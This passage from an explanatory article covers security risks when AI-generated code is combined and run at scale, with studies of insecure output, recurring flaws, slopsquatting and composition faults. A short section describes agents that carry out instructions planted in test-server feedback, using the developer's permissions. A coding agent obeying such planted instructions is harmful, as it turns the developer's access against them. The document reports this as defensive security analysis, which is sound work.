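# Security Risks of Running New Combinations of AI-Generated Code at Scale

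## What AI-generated code is and how it comes to run

AI-generated code is program text that an AI model writes, usually from a description in ordinary language. It still counts as AI-generated if a person later edits it. Early tools completed the line a programmer was typing. Many developers now use coding agents, AI models that read files, write code and run commands in a loop to complete a task. At some large software companies, these models write most of the new code, and some of it runs with little or no human review. Researchers have studied the security of individual pieces of generated code for several years, but they know much less about what happens when many pieces, each acceptable on its own, run together for the first time.

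### Basic terms

A component is any part of a piece of software that someone can write or change separately, such as a function (a named block of code that does one job), a module, a package, a configuration file or a script. For example, an online shop that stores its customers' invoices might have a function that takes an invoice number and returns the invoice.

An invariant is a condition that must stay true for a program to be correct or secure, such as "a customer can open only her own invoices". Programmers often don't write these conditions down. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's security rules forbid. For example, an online shop has a vulnerability if a customer can read a stranger's invoice by changing the invoice number in the address bar. A broken invariant can also be a less serious bug, such as an invoice that shows the wrong total, which may not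 help an attacker.

A new combination is a set of components that nobody has run, tested or reviewed together before, even if each component is old and well tested. Suppose the invoice function has worked for years inside a tool that only staff can open. If an agent then connects it to a public web page, the function and the page form a new combination, even though nobody has changed the function.

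Automatic execution means running generated code without a person reading it first. For example, a chatbot might write a short program to add up the month's invoices and run it straight away. Generated code that a reviewer approves without reading is, in effect, also executed automatically.

### Three routes to execution

The most familiar way for AI-generated code to enter a product is through a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base. A developer, or an agent working for one, submits the change. Colleagues comment on it, someone approves and merges it, and an automated pipeline builds the new version and puts it into service. A person should read the code before customers depend on it. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), described the company's generated code as "approved by engineers".

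Another AI model may review AI-generated code before a person does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, released in June 2026, reports that an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. Engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, increasingly direct and review code that Claude writes. Merged code can stay in the product for years before someone replaces it, and every later change forms a combination with it.

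Small projects may have no such gate. Someone building an app alone can accept whatever the model produces without ever opening the code, a practice that the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy named "vibe coding" in February 2025.

Coding agents also run code as a step in their own work. To fix a bug, an agent might write a script that reproduces it, install a package, change a setting and run the script again. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of its training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it isolated the debugging flag that caused the crash. This took about two hours.

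These commands rarely go through a pull request. Depending on how a team has set up the agent, a person may have to approve each command, may see it only in a log afterwards, or may never look at it. The script often lasts only minutes, but its effects can last much longer, because a changed setting or a deleted file stays that way after the script ends.

Code that an agent runs this way can also end up in a pull request. Anthropic dates the rise in code merged per engineer to 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste. An agent that tests its own change has already run it before a reviewer opens the pull request. Review can still protect the product and its users, but it is too late to protect the machine the agent worked on.

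Finally, a model can write a program to answer a single request. A manager uploads a spreadsheet to a chat assistant and asks which customers stopped ordering last year. The assistant writes a few dozen lines of code, runs them and displays a chart. The manager may not know that a program produced it. The program is useful for only seconds, and the same question tomorrow may produce a different one. Each run is then the first time that code has run on that file, with no earlier release stage in which someone could have tested it.

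### The usual checks and what each one examines

Before AI-generated code goes into a product, software teams apply the same checks they developed long before AI models wrote code. These checks differ in how much of the software they cover at once.

| Check | How it works | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A colleague reads the proposed change, usually as a list of added and deleted lines | A change |
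| Static analysis | A tool searches the program text for flaws without running it | A function or a file; some tools trace data through a whole code base |
| Functional tests | A test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one | Often a single function; larger tests cover several components |
| Dependency scanning | A tool compares the names and versions of outside packages with lists of known vulnerabilities | A package |
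| Tests of the running system | Testers or tools send requests, some of them hostile, to the program in operation | A deployed system, though only the behaviour that those requests trigger |

Most of these checks examine only part of the system, so a flaw like the one in the invoice page could get past them. The reviewer reads ten new lines that call an existing function and sees nothing wrong. The static analyser finds no dangerous pattern. A functional test logs in as a customer, requests that customer's own invoice and receives it, so the test passes. The dependency scanner reports nothing because no outside package has changed. A tester would find the flaw by logging in as one customer and requesting another's invoice, but only if she thought to try it. A reviewer might also catch it if he remembered that the function was once behind a staff login. This example is invented and does not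 show how often such flaws get past checks.

Tests of the running system come closest to examining the whole, but they cover only a sample of one version's behaviour, and the next merge produces another version. Most of the list does not apply to scripts that an agent runs during its work or to programs that answer a single request, because there is no proposed change for a colleague to review and no deployed version to test.

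### How much code AI writes

Google CEO Sundar Pichai said in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated, up from 50% the previous autumn. The share was 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Pichai did not explain how Google counts, so it is unclear whether the figure includes lines that a model suggested and an engineer then rewrote.

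Anthropic attributes to Claude more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, when it released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The figure is a share of lines merged to production, and Anthropic calls it conservative, partly because its attribution method has gaps. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but Anthropic says those estimates include scripts and experimental code. The difference matters for the routes above because a count of production code leaves out much of what agents write and run along the way.

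In an October 2026 prospectus for a stock-market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of "contributions" to its code base in September. The company did not define a contribution, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), and it acknowledged that no third party had independently verified several of its operating metrics. It also reported that the daily volume of code per engineer in the three months to the end of September was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In June the company had given a multiple of 8 for the second quarter. The two figures may not be comparable, because the June figure describes the "typical" engineer and the later one is an average, which a few people running many agents could raise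 substantially. It is also possible that output did grow more than fivefold in one quarter.

Outsiders have doubted such claims before. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed one that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made about seven months after predicting in March 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code. Other companies now publish similar numbers using their own definitions. The Russian internet company Yandex claims that 90% of its new lines of code in November 2026 were created with the help of AI, according to Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода*.

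All of these figures are self-reported, and some come from companies that sell the tools. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed work records from 718 firms and found that code review became a bottleneck after firms adopted agents. By March 2026, 95% of the firms had introduced coding agents, but agents were responsible for only 10.8% of merge requests (another name for pull requests), according to an account of the study in UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. That share is much smaller than the self-reported figures, but it measures something different. It also probably misses a good deal of AI-generated code, since a developer can open a request under her own name for code that a model wrote.

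In a 2025 survey by Sonar, a company that makes code-checking tools, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In mid-2026, JetBrains, which sells programming tools, found that 90% of the professional developers it surveyed used coding agents at work at least once a week, its representative told Gulf News (*90% of developers surveyed now use AI coding agents at work*). The JetBrains figure doesn't show how much of the developers' code the agents wrote.

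Together, these figures make it likely that models write most new code at a few leading technology companies. The share across the industry is probably lower, and nobody has measured it well. Total volume is easier to count. Anthropic reports that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded roughly one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of about 14 billion a year. Commits vary greatly in size and people make many of them, so the increase is only a rough guide to the amount of generated code.

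### The question in two parts

New combinations of AI-generated code pose a distinct security problem only if two conditions hold. First, combining parts must create flaws that the parts lack on their own. Otherwise, checking each part well would be enough, and the problem would be the familiar one of insecure code. Second, scale must make these flaws appear faster than checks can find them. Programmers have always joined parts that nobody had tested together, so anything special about AI here must come from the volume of code, the speed at which it changes, or the fact that no person reads it.

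Volume is a worry because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of components. A program with *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 499,500 for 1,000 components and about 32 million for 8,000. Eight times as many components therefore yield about 64 times as many pairs. Most pairs never interact, and the formula doesn't show how many of the others are dangerous, but there are too many combinations to examine one by one.

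The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an early statement of the wider concern, *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024). It described three kinds of risk: models write insecure code; attackers can manipulate the models themselves, for instance by planting malicious examples in the training data; and insecure output can end up in public repositories from which developers train later models. The team also expected small organisations to suffer more harm because they have fewer resources for checking code.

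Ji and colleagues argued that organisations could handle insecure AI-generated code within their existing security frameworks by giving it more weight. They did not consider it a "novel risk category", because people have always written insecure code. That conclusion is reasonable for individual pieces of code, which is what they tested. They had five models write short C programs from prompts that other researchers had designed to elicit bugs, and a checking tool flagged bugs in about 48% of the programs.

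The researchers did not examine flaws that arise from combining parts that are acceptable on their own, and their test was very unlikely to find any. One of the models, from the company Mistral, tended to write a single function where the tool needed a complete program. The tool could not compile these fragments, so they were counted as errors even though some may have been correct. Whether such a function is safe depends partly on the code that calls it, and these functions had no calling code.

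Ji and colleagues mentioned automatic execution only in passing, noting that some models could also run the code they wrote and display the output. That brief mention was fair for tests on the models of early 2024. By June 2026, Anthropic was describing agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

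## How often generated code is insecure, and how the same flaws recur

Ji and colleagues found bugs in about 48% of the programs they tested in 2024. Later studies have reported rates from about a third to about four fifths, which vary largely because the studies set different tasks and judge security differently. A rate alone doesn't show whether each program has its own flaw or many programs share one. This matters at scale because a shared flaw can expose thousands of programs at once.

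### Rates for short functions and whole projects

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a series of tests covering more than 100 models. In each round, a model completes 80 short functions, each from a comment that describes what the function should do. There are five tasks for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of weakness. Each function can be written securely or insecurely, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the code for known flaws.

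Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56% in July 2026, compared with 55% in the first report. Nearly all of the output now has correct syntax, up from about half in 2023. The best of the 11 newly tested models, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the tasks. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that models built for coding did no better than general-purpose ones and that size made almost no difference. Models that reason before they answer did slightly better than those that don't, with pass rates of 56% and 51%.

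The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) points out that Veracode has an interest in alarming results because it sells tools that find and fix such flaws. Veracode has, however, run the same test each time. The models worked without agent software or human review, so the 44% failure rate may differ from the rate in code that reaches customers.

The average combines very different results for different weaknesses. Models avoided weak cryptography in 87% of the relevant tasks and SQL injection, in which a user's input becomes part of a database command, in 83%. But they avoided cross-site scripting, in which one user's text runs as code in another user's browser, in only 15%. They avoided log injection, in which a user's text creates false entries in a program's log, in 12%.

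The headline pass rate of 56% therefore depends heavily on which weaknesses Veracode chose to test. Testing only SQL injection and cryptography would have produced a pass rate of about 85%, and testing only the other two would have produced about 14%. The equally weighted average of all four is 49%, so the breakdown probably covers a different set of models from the headline figure.

Veracode suggests that models do well where a standard pattern is enough. A model can avoid SQL injection by always writing database queries in one safe form. Avoiding cross-site scripting requires knowing where a piece of text came from and where it will appear, which often depends on other functions. A scanner that checks only one function also lacks this kind of context, so it may report a flaw that the rest of the program would prevent.

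Coding agents can read the rest of the program. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 186 feature requests from real Python projects averaging 236,000 lines of code. Each task in their benchmark, SusVibes, is based on a vulnerability that developers introduced and later fixed. The researchers took the version of the project from before the fix, removed the feature that contained the flaw and asked an agent to write that feature again. The request described what the feature should do and gave no security guidance.

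The project's existing tests then checked whether the agent's feature worked, and the security tests that developers had added with the fix checked whether the flaw had returned. A security test can reject a safe solution just because it differs from the original one, so the researchers read every security test and rewrote the ones that had this problem.

SWE-agent, a program that lets a model work in a code base, produced the most working solutions when it ran Claude 4 Sonnet. This pairing passed the functional tests in 57% of tasks but passed both the functional and security tests in only 11.8%, so about 79% of its working solutions failed the security tests. Across all 12 pairings of agent software and model, the share of tasks with a working and secure solution ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%. Running Claude 4 Sonnet in Claude Code instead of SWE-agent lowered this share from 11.8% to 5.9%.

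A more capable model did not necessarily write safer code. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro produced working solutions for 37.1% of the tasks, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 35% of each model's working solutions were secure.

One of the failures was in Django, a popular framework for building websites. The agent had to write a function that checks a password against a stored one. A secure version takes about the same time whether or not the account has a usable password. The agent's version skipped the slow calculation and returned immediately when there was no usable password. An attacker who timed the replies could work out which usernames existed. The function gave the right answer every time, so it passed the functional tests.

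In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 105 tasks from 41 C and C++ projects. Programs in these languages manage memory directly, and a mistake such as writing past the end of a reserved block can let an attacker take control. Each task starts an agent from the code as it was just before a developer introduced a memory flaw. To find that point, the researchers took a program designed to trigger the flaw and ran it against successive versions of the code. It had to trigger the flaw in the version after the developer's change but not in the version before. Only 254 of 4,993 recorded vulnerabilities met this condition, and further filters left 105.

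The best pairing, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced a working and secure change in 25 of the 105 tasks (23.8%). Some of the other 80 changes did not work, and others worked but triggered a scanner warning that may have been a false alarm, so not all 80 were insecure.

| Study | Task | Who wrote the code | How security was judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode | 80 short functions in four languages | Models without agent software | The company's own scanner | 56% secure on average |
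| Zhao and colleagues | 186 features in Python projects | 12 pairings of agent software and model | Tests for the original flaw | 3.8% to 12.9% working and secure |
| Chen and colleagues | 105 changes to C and C++ projects | Coding agents with various models | A program that triggers the original flaw, plus a scanner | 23.8% working and secure for the best pairing |

### Why the rates differ

The choice of tasks probably matters most. Every SusVibes and SecureVibeBench task comes from a place where a developer made a security mistake, so the original human code would score zero on both benchmarks. A low score shows that agents often fail in the same places, not that they write worse code than people or that 79% of ordinary features contain a flaw. Veracode also chose functions with a known insecure solution, whereas much everyday programming, such as changing the layout of a page, involves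 no security decision.

The three tests also measure different things. Veracode counts a function as secure if its scanner finds no flaw, whether or not the function works. The two agent benchmarks require code that is both working and secure, so an agent can fail just because the task is hard. SusVibes reports non-working and insecure solutions separately. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced no working solution for 43% of the tasks, a working but insecure one for about 45%, and a working and secure one for about 12%.

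The measured share of insecure code can also double depending on how security is judged. *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code* (Peng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) applied two methods to the same 3,700 snippets of Python and C, written by five open models that each answered 148 prompts five times. Four scanners together flagged 34.2% of the snippets. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked each snippet against nine security rules and found a violation in 68.8%.

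The scanners missed all 536 snippets in which the AI judge found no proper check of the user's permissions. Scanners are good at recognising dangerous code, but the problem here is missing code. The AI judge may also be wrong in many cases. It read the snippets without running them, and the researchers manually reviewed only 36, in a pilot before the full run. One scanner, Flawfinder, flagged 823 snippets for possible writes past the end of a buffer, while the judge flagged 785, so they disagreed about at least 38 snippets. The study doesn't establish which was right.

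A program that triggers a flaw is stronger evidence than a warning, because it shows the flaw is real. But it tests for one particular flaw and can miss a different one a few lines away. Scanners and AI judges cover more kinds of flaw but raise more false alarms.

SusVibes and SecureVibeBench tested models from 2025, so newer agents may well score higher. Veracode's flat average is a reason to doubt that security improves automatically as models get better at other things, but Veracode tested short functions written without agent software.

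### Comparison with human code

A fair comparison of code by people and models needs both to write for the same purpose. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. Each pair contains a function that a person wrote for an open-source project and a version that a model wrote from a short description of that function. The models were from the OpenAI GPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder families.

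A scanner found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI-generated Python and Java than in the human-written code. In C, however, the AI-generated code had fewer high-severity memory problems than the human-written code.

The AI-generated functions were about half as long as the human ones, which may explain part of the result in C, since a shorter function has fewer places to misuse memory. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the human functions came from projects that developers had maintained and extended, while the models received only a short description. Developers who knew the project may have handled cases that the description left out.

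The researchers also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from a set they had selected because it often produced problems. The scanner reported security findings in about a third of its solutions. We can infer little from that rate about ordinary work, but the problem persists in a much stronger model.

*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined changes made between 2022 and 2025 to the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, along with more than 7,000 code changes linked to publicly recorded vulnerabilities. AI-generated code was most common in tests, documentation and code that connects components, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical configuration.

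This division of work makes raw counts hard to compare. If people write most of the code that handles passwords and permissions, they may introduce more serious vulnerabilities even if they are more careful. Some kinds of weakness were still overrepresented in the AI-generated code. Where review was shallow, flaws AI introduced also lasted longer and spread to more files.

Wang and colleagues used a detector to guess whether a person or an AI wrote each piece of code, because most projects don't record this. They tested the detector on AI-generated samples and on code from 2008 to 2010, which people must have written because AI code generators didn't exist yet. But a detector could score well on this test partly by telling old code from new, and it could then mistake modern human code for AI output.

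Together, the two studies don't support a general claim that AI-generated code is less secure than human code. AI-generated code looks less secure in Python and Java and possibly more secure in C, at least for the models tested. The case for a distinct problem at scale depends more on the same flaws recurring.

### The same flaws in different programs

Wang and colleagues found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects. They suggest that the projects shared a model rather than developers. People also copy insecure examples from the same tutorials, so repetition alone doesn't prove that a model was responsible. Controlled experiments offer better evidence because researchers know which model wrote each program.

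Peng and colleagues compared the five models prompt by prompt. Each model produced at least one violation on the same 94 of the 148 prompts, and none produced a violation on 3 others. The models therefore agreed on 65.5% of the prompts, which the researchers take as evidence that the prompt matters more than the model.

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Each model had five attempts at each prompt and failed the prompt if any attempt contained a violation. The published figures imply that each model failed roughly 80% to 90% of the prompts. Five models with those failure rates would all fail about 40% to 50% of the prompts even if their failures were unrelated. The actual share was 63.5%, so the models do fail together more often than they would by chance, but the 65.5% figure makes the effect look larger than it is.

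The five models are also fairly small, with 4.5 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The result may not hold for the larger models that companies use for most of their work.

Weaknesses also appeared together within a snippet. Of the snippets with weak cryptography, 57% also contained a password or secret key written directly into the code, compared with about 26% of all snippets with any violation. The ratio of these two shares, called lift, is 2.23. A lift of 1 would mean the two weaknesses were unrelated.

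However, the 26% includes snippets that had no use for a password. A login page needs both passwords and cryptography, while a function that sorts a list needs neither, so some of the clustering reflects what the prompts asked for. The researchers' own analysis supports this reading, since prompts about databases and authentication were the best predictors of that cluster. The clusters are still useful, because a reviewer who finds a password in the code has good reason to check the cryptography and permissions as well.

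*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a feature, such as registering an account or uploading a file, came with the same flaws in different programs. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, wrote 1,050 complete web applications, and two scanners listed the flaws.

The recurrence score for a given feature ranged from 31% for Grok to 51% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flaws also recurred across unrelated kinds of application, such as online shops and internal business tools, with scores from 42% to 59%. Every model scored higher across kinds of application than within a single kind. Kordonsky and colleagues conclude that many flaws come from a model's general coding patterns rather than from the subject of the application.

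Each model's flaws recur regularly enough to predict. The researchers used each model's earlier programs to list the flaws they expected in a new one. With one of the scanners, the list included at least one flaw that the scanner then reported in 69% of cases, compared with 10% for a random list of the same length. When they used the list for a different model, its coverage of the actual flaws fell by a factor of 1.36, to about three quarters of what it had been. Some recurring flaws are specific to one model, but many seem to be shared across models.

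These are scanner findings, and most have not been shown to be exploitable. In a manual check of a sample, 82% of one scanner's findings and 74% of the other's were genuine insecure patterns. False alarms can also recur, because a scanner that wrongly flags harmless code will flag it again whenever a model writes the same code.

Rewording the request does not reliably remove the flaws. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) compared four Python coding prompts with increasing emphasis on security. Some weaknesses became less common, but the most frequent types remained common throughout. For one of the two models, the scanners rated between 21% and 24% of findings as severe with every prompt.

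More specific advice helped a little in SusVibes. When Zhao and colleagues told SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, that share rose to 14.5%, but the share of working solutions, secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%. A developer who asks for secure code may therefore get somewhat safer code but also more features that don't work.

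### Why shared causes matter

Suppose models write 1,000 programs, each with a 10% chance of containing a certain flaw. On average, 100 programs will have it. How much the actual number differs from 100 depends on whether the flaws have a common cause.

If the programs are independent of each other, the number of flawed programs has a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. The number of flawed programs will usually be between about 80 and 120. The chance of 150 or more is less than one in a million.

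Now suppose a single cause decides the outcome for all 1,000 programs, such as a habit the model either has or lacks. There is a 10% chance that all of them are flawed and a 90% chance that none are. The average is still 100 flawed programs, but the standard deviation is 300.

Real programs are probably somewhere in between. If any two programs have the same correlation *ρ*, a number that is 0 for unrelated flaws and 1 for a wholly shared cause, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

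*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

where *n* is the number of programs and *p* is the chance of a flaw in each. With 1,000 programs and a 10% chance, this gives the following values.

| Correlation between programs | Average number of flawed programs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small study, more than triples the standard deviation. The effect grows with the number of programs because each new program is correlated with all the others. The studies of recurrence suggest the correlation is above zero, but they don't measure it for software in use. They also cover programs with similar features, and two programs that do entirely different things may have little in common even if the same model wrote both.

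When many programs share a flaw, an attack that works on one is likely to work on many others, so attackers have reason to put more effort into developing it. The same applies to flaws that arise only when two pieces of code are combined, since a model that habitually writes both pieces the same way will repeat the unsafe combination.

Defenders can also benefit from repetition. If a flaw has a wholly shared cause, checking one program shows whether the other 999 have it too, which isn't possible when flaws are independent. One new scanner rule may also find every copy. But defenders have to know where the copies are, which is difficult if the programs belong to hundreds of companies that don't know they used the same model.

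Switching between models spreads the risk from recurring flaws specific to one model, but not from those that models share.

### Invented package names

Programs often rely on packages that other people publish in public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes repeat the mistake of telling developers to install a package with a plausible name that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails.

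Almost anyone can publish a package under an unused name. An attacker who notices that a model keeps inventing the same package name can register it and publish malicious code there. The next developer or agent to follow the model's suggestion installs the attacker's code. Security specialists call this slopsquatting. The attack depends on repetition, because a name that a model invents only once is of little use.

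In *We Have a Package for You!* (USENIX Security 2025), Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend packages that do not exist. They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented more than 205,000 different package names.

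The researchers then reran prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name appeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never appeared again in 39%. An attacker could therefore find the names that recur reliably just by asking a model the same questions repeatedly. The models in the study are now old, and current ones may invent names much less often. A low rate can still lead to many installations if enough people and agents ask similar questions.

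The usual dependency scan offers limited protection here, because a newly registered malicious package may not be on any list of known vulnerabilities. Checking that the package exists doesn't help either once the attacker has registered the name. A team can reduce the risk by allowing only packages it has already approved, or by refusing very new ones.

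## How parts that are safe alone become unsafe together

Some flaws appear only when two pieces of code that are safe alone run together. A malicious package, by contrast, is dangerous in any program that installs it.

### A worked example: the permission cache

A hypothetical file-sharing service keeps its permissions in a database table. Each row contains a user, a file, and "yes" or "no". Whenever someone asks for a file, the service looks up the row for that user and file. To remove a user's access, an administrator presses a button that runs the revoke function, which sets the user's rows to "no".

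The lookups are slow, so a developer or a coding agent writes change A, which adds a cache that keeps each answer in fast memory for 24 hours. An outdated "yes" would be dangerous, so change A also makes the revoke function delete the user's entries from the cache. The test for change A gives access to a user called Dana, opens a file as Dana, revokes her access and tries to open the file again. The second attempt fails, as it should.

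Meanwhile, someone else writes change B. When a contract with an outside firm ends, administrators have to remove 40 people one at a time. Change B adds a button that sets all their rows to "no" with a single database command. The version of the code this author started from has no cache, so the result is the same as running the revoke function 40 times. Change B also passes its test, which gives three users access, presses the new button and checks that none of them can open the file.

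The two changes edit different files, so the version-control system merges them without reporting a conflict. The service then behaves like this:

| Time | Event | Dana's row in the database | Dana's entry in the cache | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | Dana opens the file | yes | yes (new) | The file opens |
| Monday 9:05 | An administrator presses the bulk button | no | yes | |
| Monday 9:06 | Dana opens the file again | no | yes | The file opens |
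| Tuesday 9:00 | The cache entry expires | no | none | |
| Tuesday 9:01 | Dana tries again | no | no (new) | The service refuses |

Dana keeps her access for almost 24 hours after the administrator removes it. This is interference, a failure that appears only when the two changes run together.

Running both tests again on the merged version would not catch this bug. The test for change B never opens the file before revoking access in bulk, so the cache is empty, and the service reads the database and correctly denies access. To expose the bug, a test would have to give users access, open the file, revoke access in bulk, and then open the file again. Anyone who doesn't know about the cache would see no reason to open the file before revoking access.

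The invariant is that once an administrator revokes a user's access, every later request from that user fails. Both authors knew this and tested for it, but neither wrote down the narrower condition their own code needed. Change A works only if every revocation goes through the revoke function, and change B works only if every request reads the database. Each condition was true when its author relied on it, but each change made the other's condition false.

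Several checks could have caught the fault, but all of them would have had to look beyond the lines that changed. The reviewer of change B would have had to search for all the code that reads the permissions table, and the reviewer of change A for all the code that writes to it. Only the reviewer of whichever change merged second could have caught the fault, because the first change was harmless without the second. A static analysis tool would have needed a rule that only the revoke function may set a permission to "no". The database could also have enforced that rule by refusing such writes from any other code, and change B would then have failed its own test long before the merge.

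### Common forms of unsafe combination

The bulk button creates a new path that skips an existing cleaning step. Similarly, the online shop's invoice function relied on the staff login to keep customers out, so when an agent connected the function to a public page, customers could bypass that check. Making the function itself check who owns the invoice also protects any code that calls it later.

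A check can also run too early. Suppose an upload service rejects file names that contain "../", which means "go up one folder", and another component then decodes names from the encoded form browsers use. A name containing "%2e%2e%2f" passes the check, but decoding turns that text into "../", so the service may write the file outside the upload folder. Decoding names before checking them prevents this.

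Two components may read the same input differently. A payment request might contain the field "account" twice, first with the customer's own number and then with a stranger's. If the component that checks permission uses the first value and the component that moves the money uses the last, the payment uses an account that was never checked. To prevent this, the service can reject requests with repeated fields, or read each request once and pass the result to both components.

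Combining components can also be unsafe when one with broad permissions acts for someone with few. Suppose a reporting service can read every customer's records because staff need it to, and a developer lets the public chatbot request reports from it. If the service checks that the chatbot is allowed to make requests but not which customer is using it, one customer can obtain another's records. Security specialists call a component like this reporting service a confused deputy. The usual defence is for the chatbot to send the customer's identity with the request and for the service to check that customer's permissions.

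A coding agent can become a confused deputy too. *CARI* (2026) describes attacks in which an attacker controls a running component, such as a test server, and puts instructions in the feedback it returns. A developer's agent reads the feedback during normal work and carries out the instructions with the developer's permissions, which the attacker never had.

Finally, one program may rely on something that another left behind. Suppose an agent fixed an installation last month with a script that let every account on the machine write to a plug-in folder, and the folder still has that setting. A new program loads any plug-in it finds there, which would be safe if only administrators could add them. The script and the program never run at the same time, and the script may no longer exist. The program can prevent the problem by checking who can write to the folder before it loads anything.

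### Assumptions and guarantees

In all these cases, one component depends on a condition that another component doesn't maintain. Computer scientists formalize this with assume-guarantee reasoning, which describes each component by an assumption *A* about its environment and a guarantee *G* that holds as long as *A* does.

Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, set out when such components add up to a system that keeps its own guarantee. There are three conditions:

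1. Each component keeps its guarantee whenever its assumption holds.
2. Every component's assumption follows from the guarantees of the components, together with whatever the system as a whole may assume about the outside world.
3. The components' guarantees together imply the guarantee of the whole system.

The permission cache meets the first condition because change A refuses revoked users if every revocation goes through the revoke function, and change B refuses them if every request reads the database. It fails the second condition because neither change guarantees what the other assumes. Testing a component alone gives evidence only about the first condition, so a team could keep improving the tests for each change and never find the fault.

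The method looks circular, since one component's guarantee may depend on another's, which depends on the first. Abadi and Lamport show that this circularity is sometimes harmless. In their example, two devices can send each other numbers. The first is guaranteed never to send a 1 as long as it never receives a 2, and the second is guaranteed never to send a 2 as long as it never receives a 1. When an engineer connects them, neither a 1 nor a 2 is ever sent.

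The argument fails if we replace "never" with "eventually". The first device then guarantees that it will eventually send a 1 if it eventually receives a 2, and the second guarantees that it will eventually send a 2 if it eventually receives a 1. If each device waits for the other to send first, both guarantees hold, but neither device ever sends anything.

The difference is that a "never" guarantee, unlike an "eventually" guarantee, can fail only at a particular moment. The first device to send a forbidden number would break its guarantee while its assumption still held, and its description rules that out. In a later version of the method, Abadi and Lamport make this explicit by requiring each guarantee to hold at least one step longer than its assumption. The method suits many security rules because they are "never" guarantees, such as "a revoked user never gets in."

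In practice, developers rarely write down what a component assumes about its surroundings. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, observe that when a designer splits one system into components, the surroundings of each component are the other components and are "usually left implicit". A reusable component needs an explicit assumption because its author doesn't know where people will use it. Generated code can easily go from being part of one system to being reused in others. An agent writes a function for one program, and months later another agent calls it from somewhere else, although nobody has written down what the function assumes.

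The 1995 paper also includes an example much like the permission cache. Two processes find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *a* and *b*, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. One process changes only *a* and the other only *b*. In a more detailed version, the first process copies *b* and then subtracts the copy. This is safe even though the copy could be out of date, because the second process never changes *b* while *a* is larger.

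Now suppose someone adds a third process that can also change *b*. With *a* = 6 and *b* = 4, the first process copies the 4. The new process then sets *b* to 3, and the first process subtracts the 4 it copied, which leaves *a* = 2. The two original processes then reduce 2 and 3 to 1, but the greatest common divisor of 6 and 3 is 3. The first process's code hasn't changed, but it was correct only because nothing else changed *b* between the copy and the subtraction.

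Writing an assumption down helps the next author but doesn't make it true. In their 1993 paper, Abadi and Lamport describe a system that assumes its user won't press two keys at once, although the user still can. A comment beside the cache wouldn't enforce its assumption either, and an agent working on another file might never read it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) proposes that people and AI models assemble software from reviewed modules with explicit interface contracts, so that tools can check whether two modules fit. This would enforce some assumptions, but only for modules that someone has reviewed and described correctly.

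### When secrecy fails after connection

Connecting components can break a security property that has been proven for each of them. The best-studied case is secrecy in a system where "high" users handle secrets and "low" users should learn nothing about those secrets.

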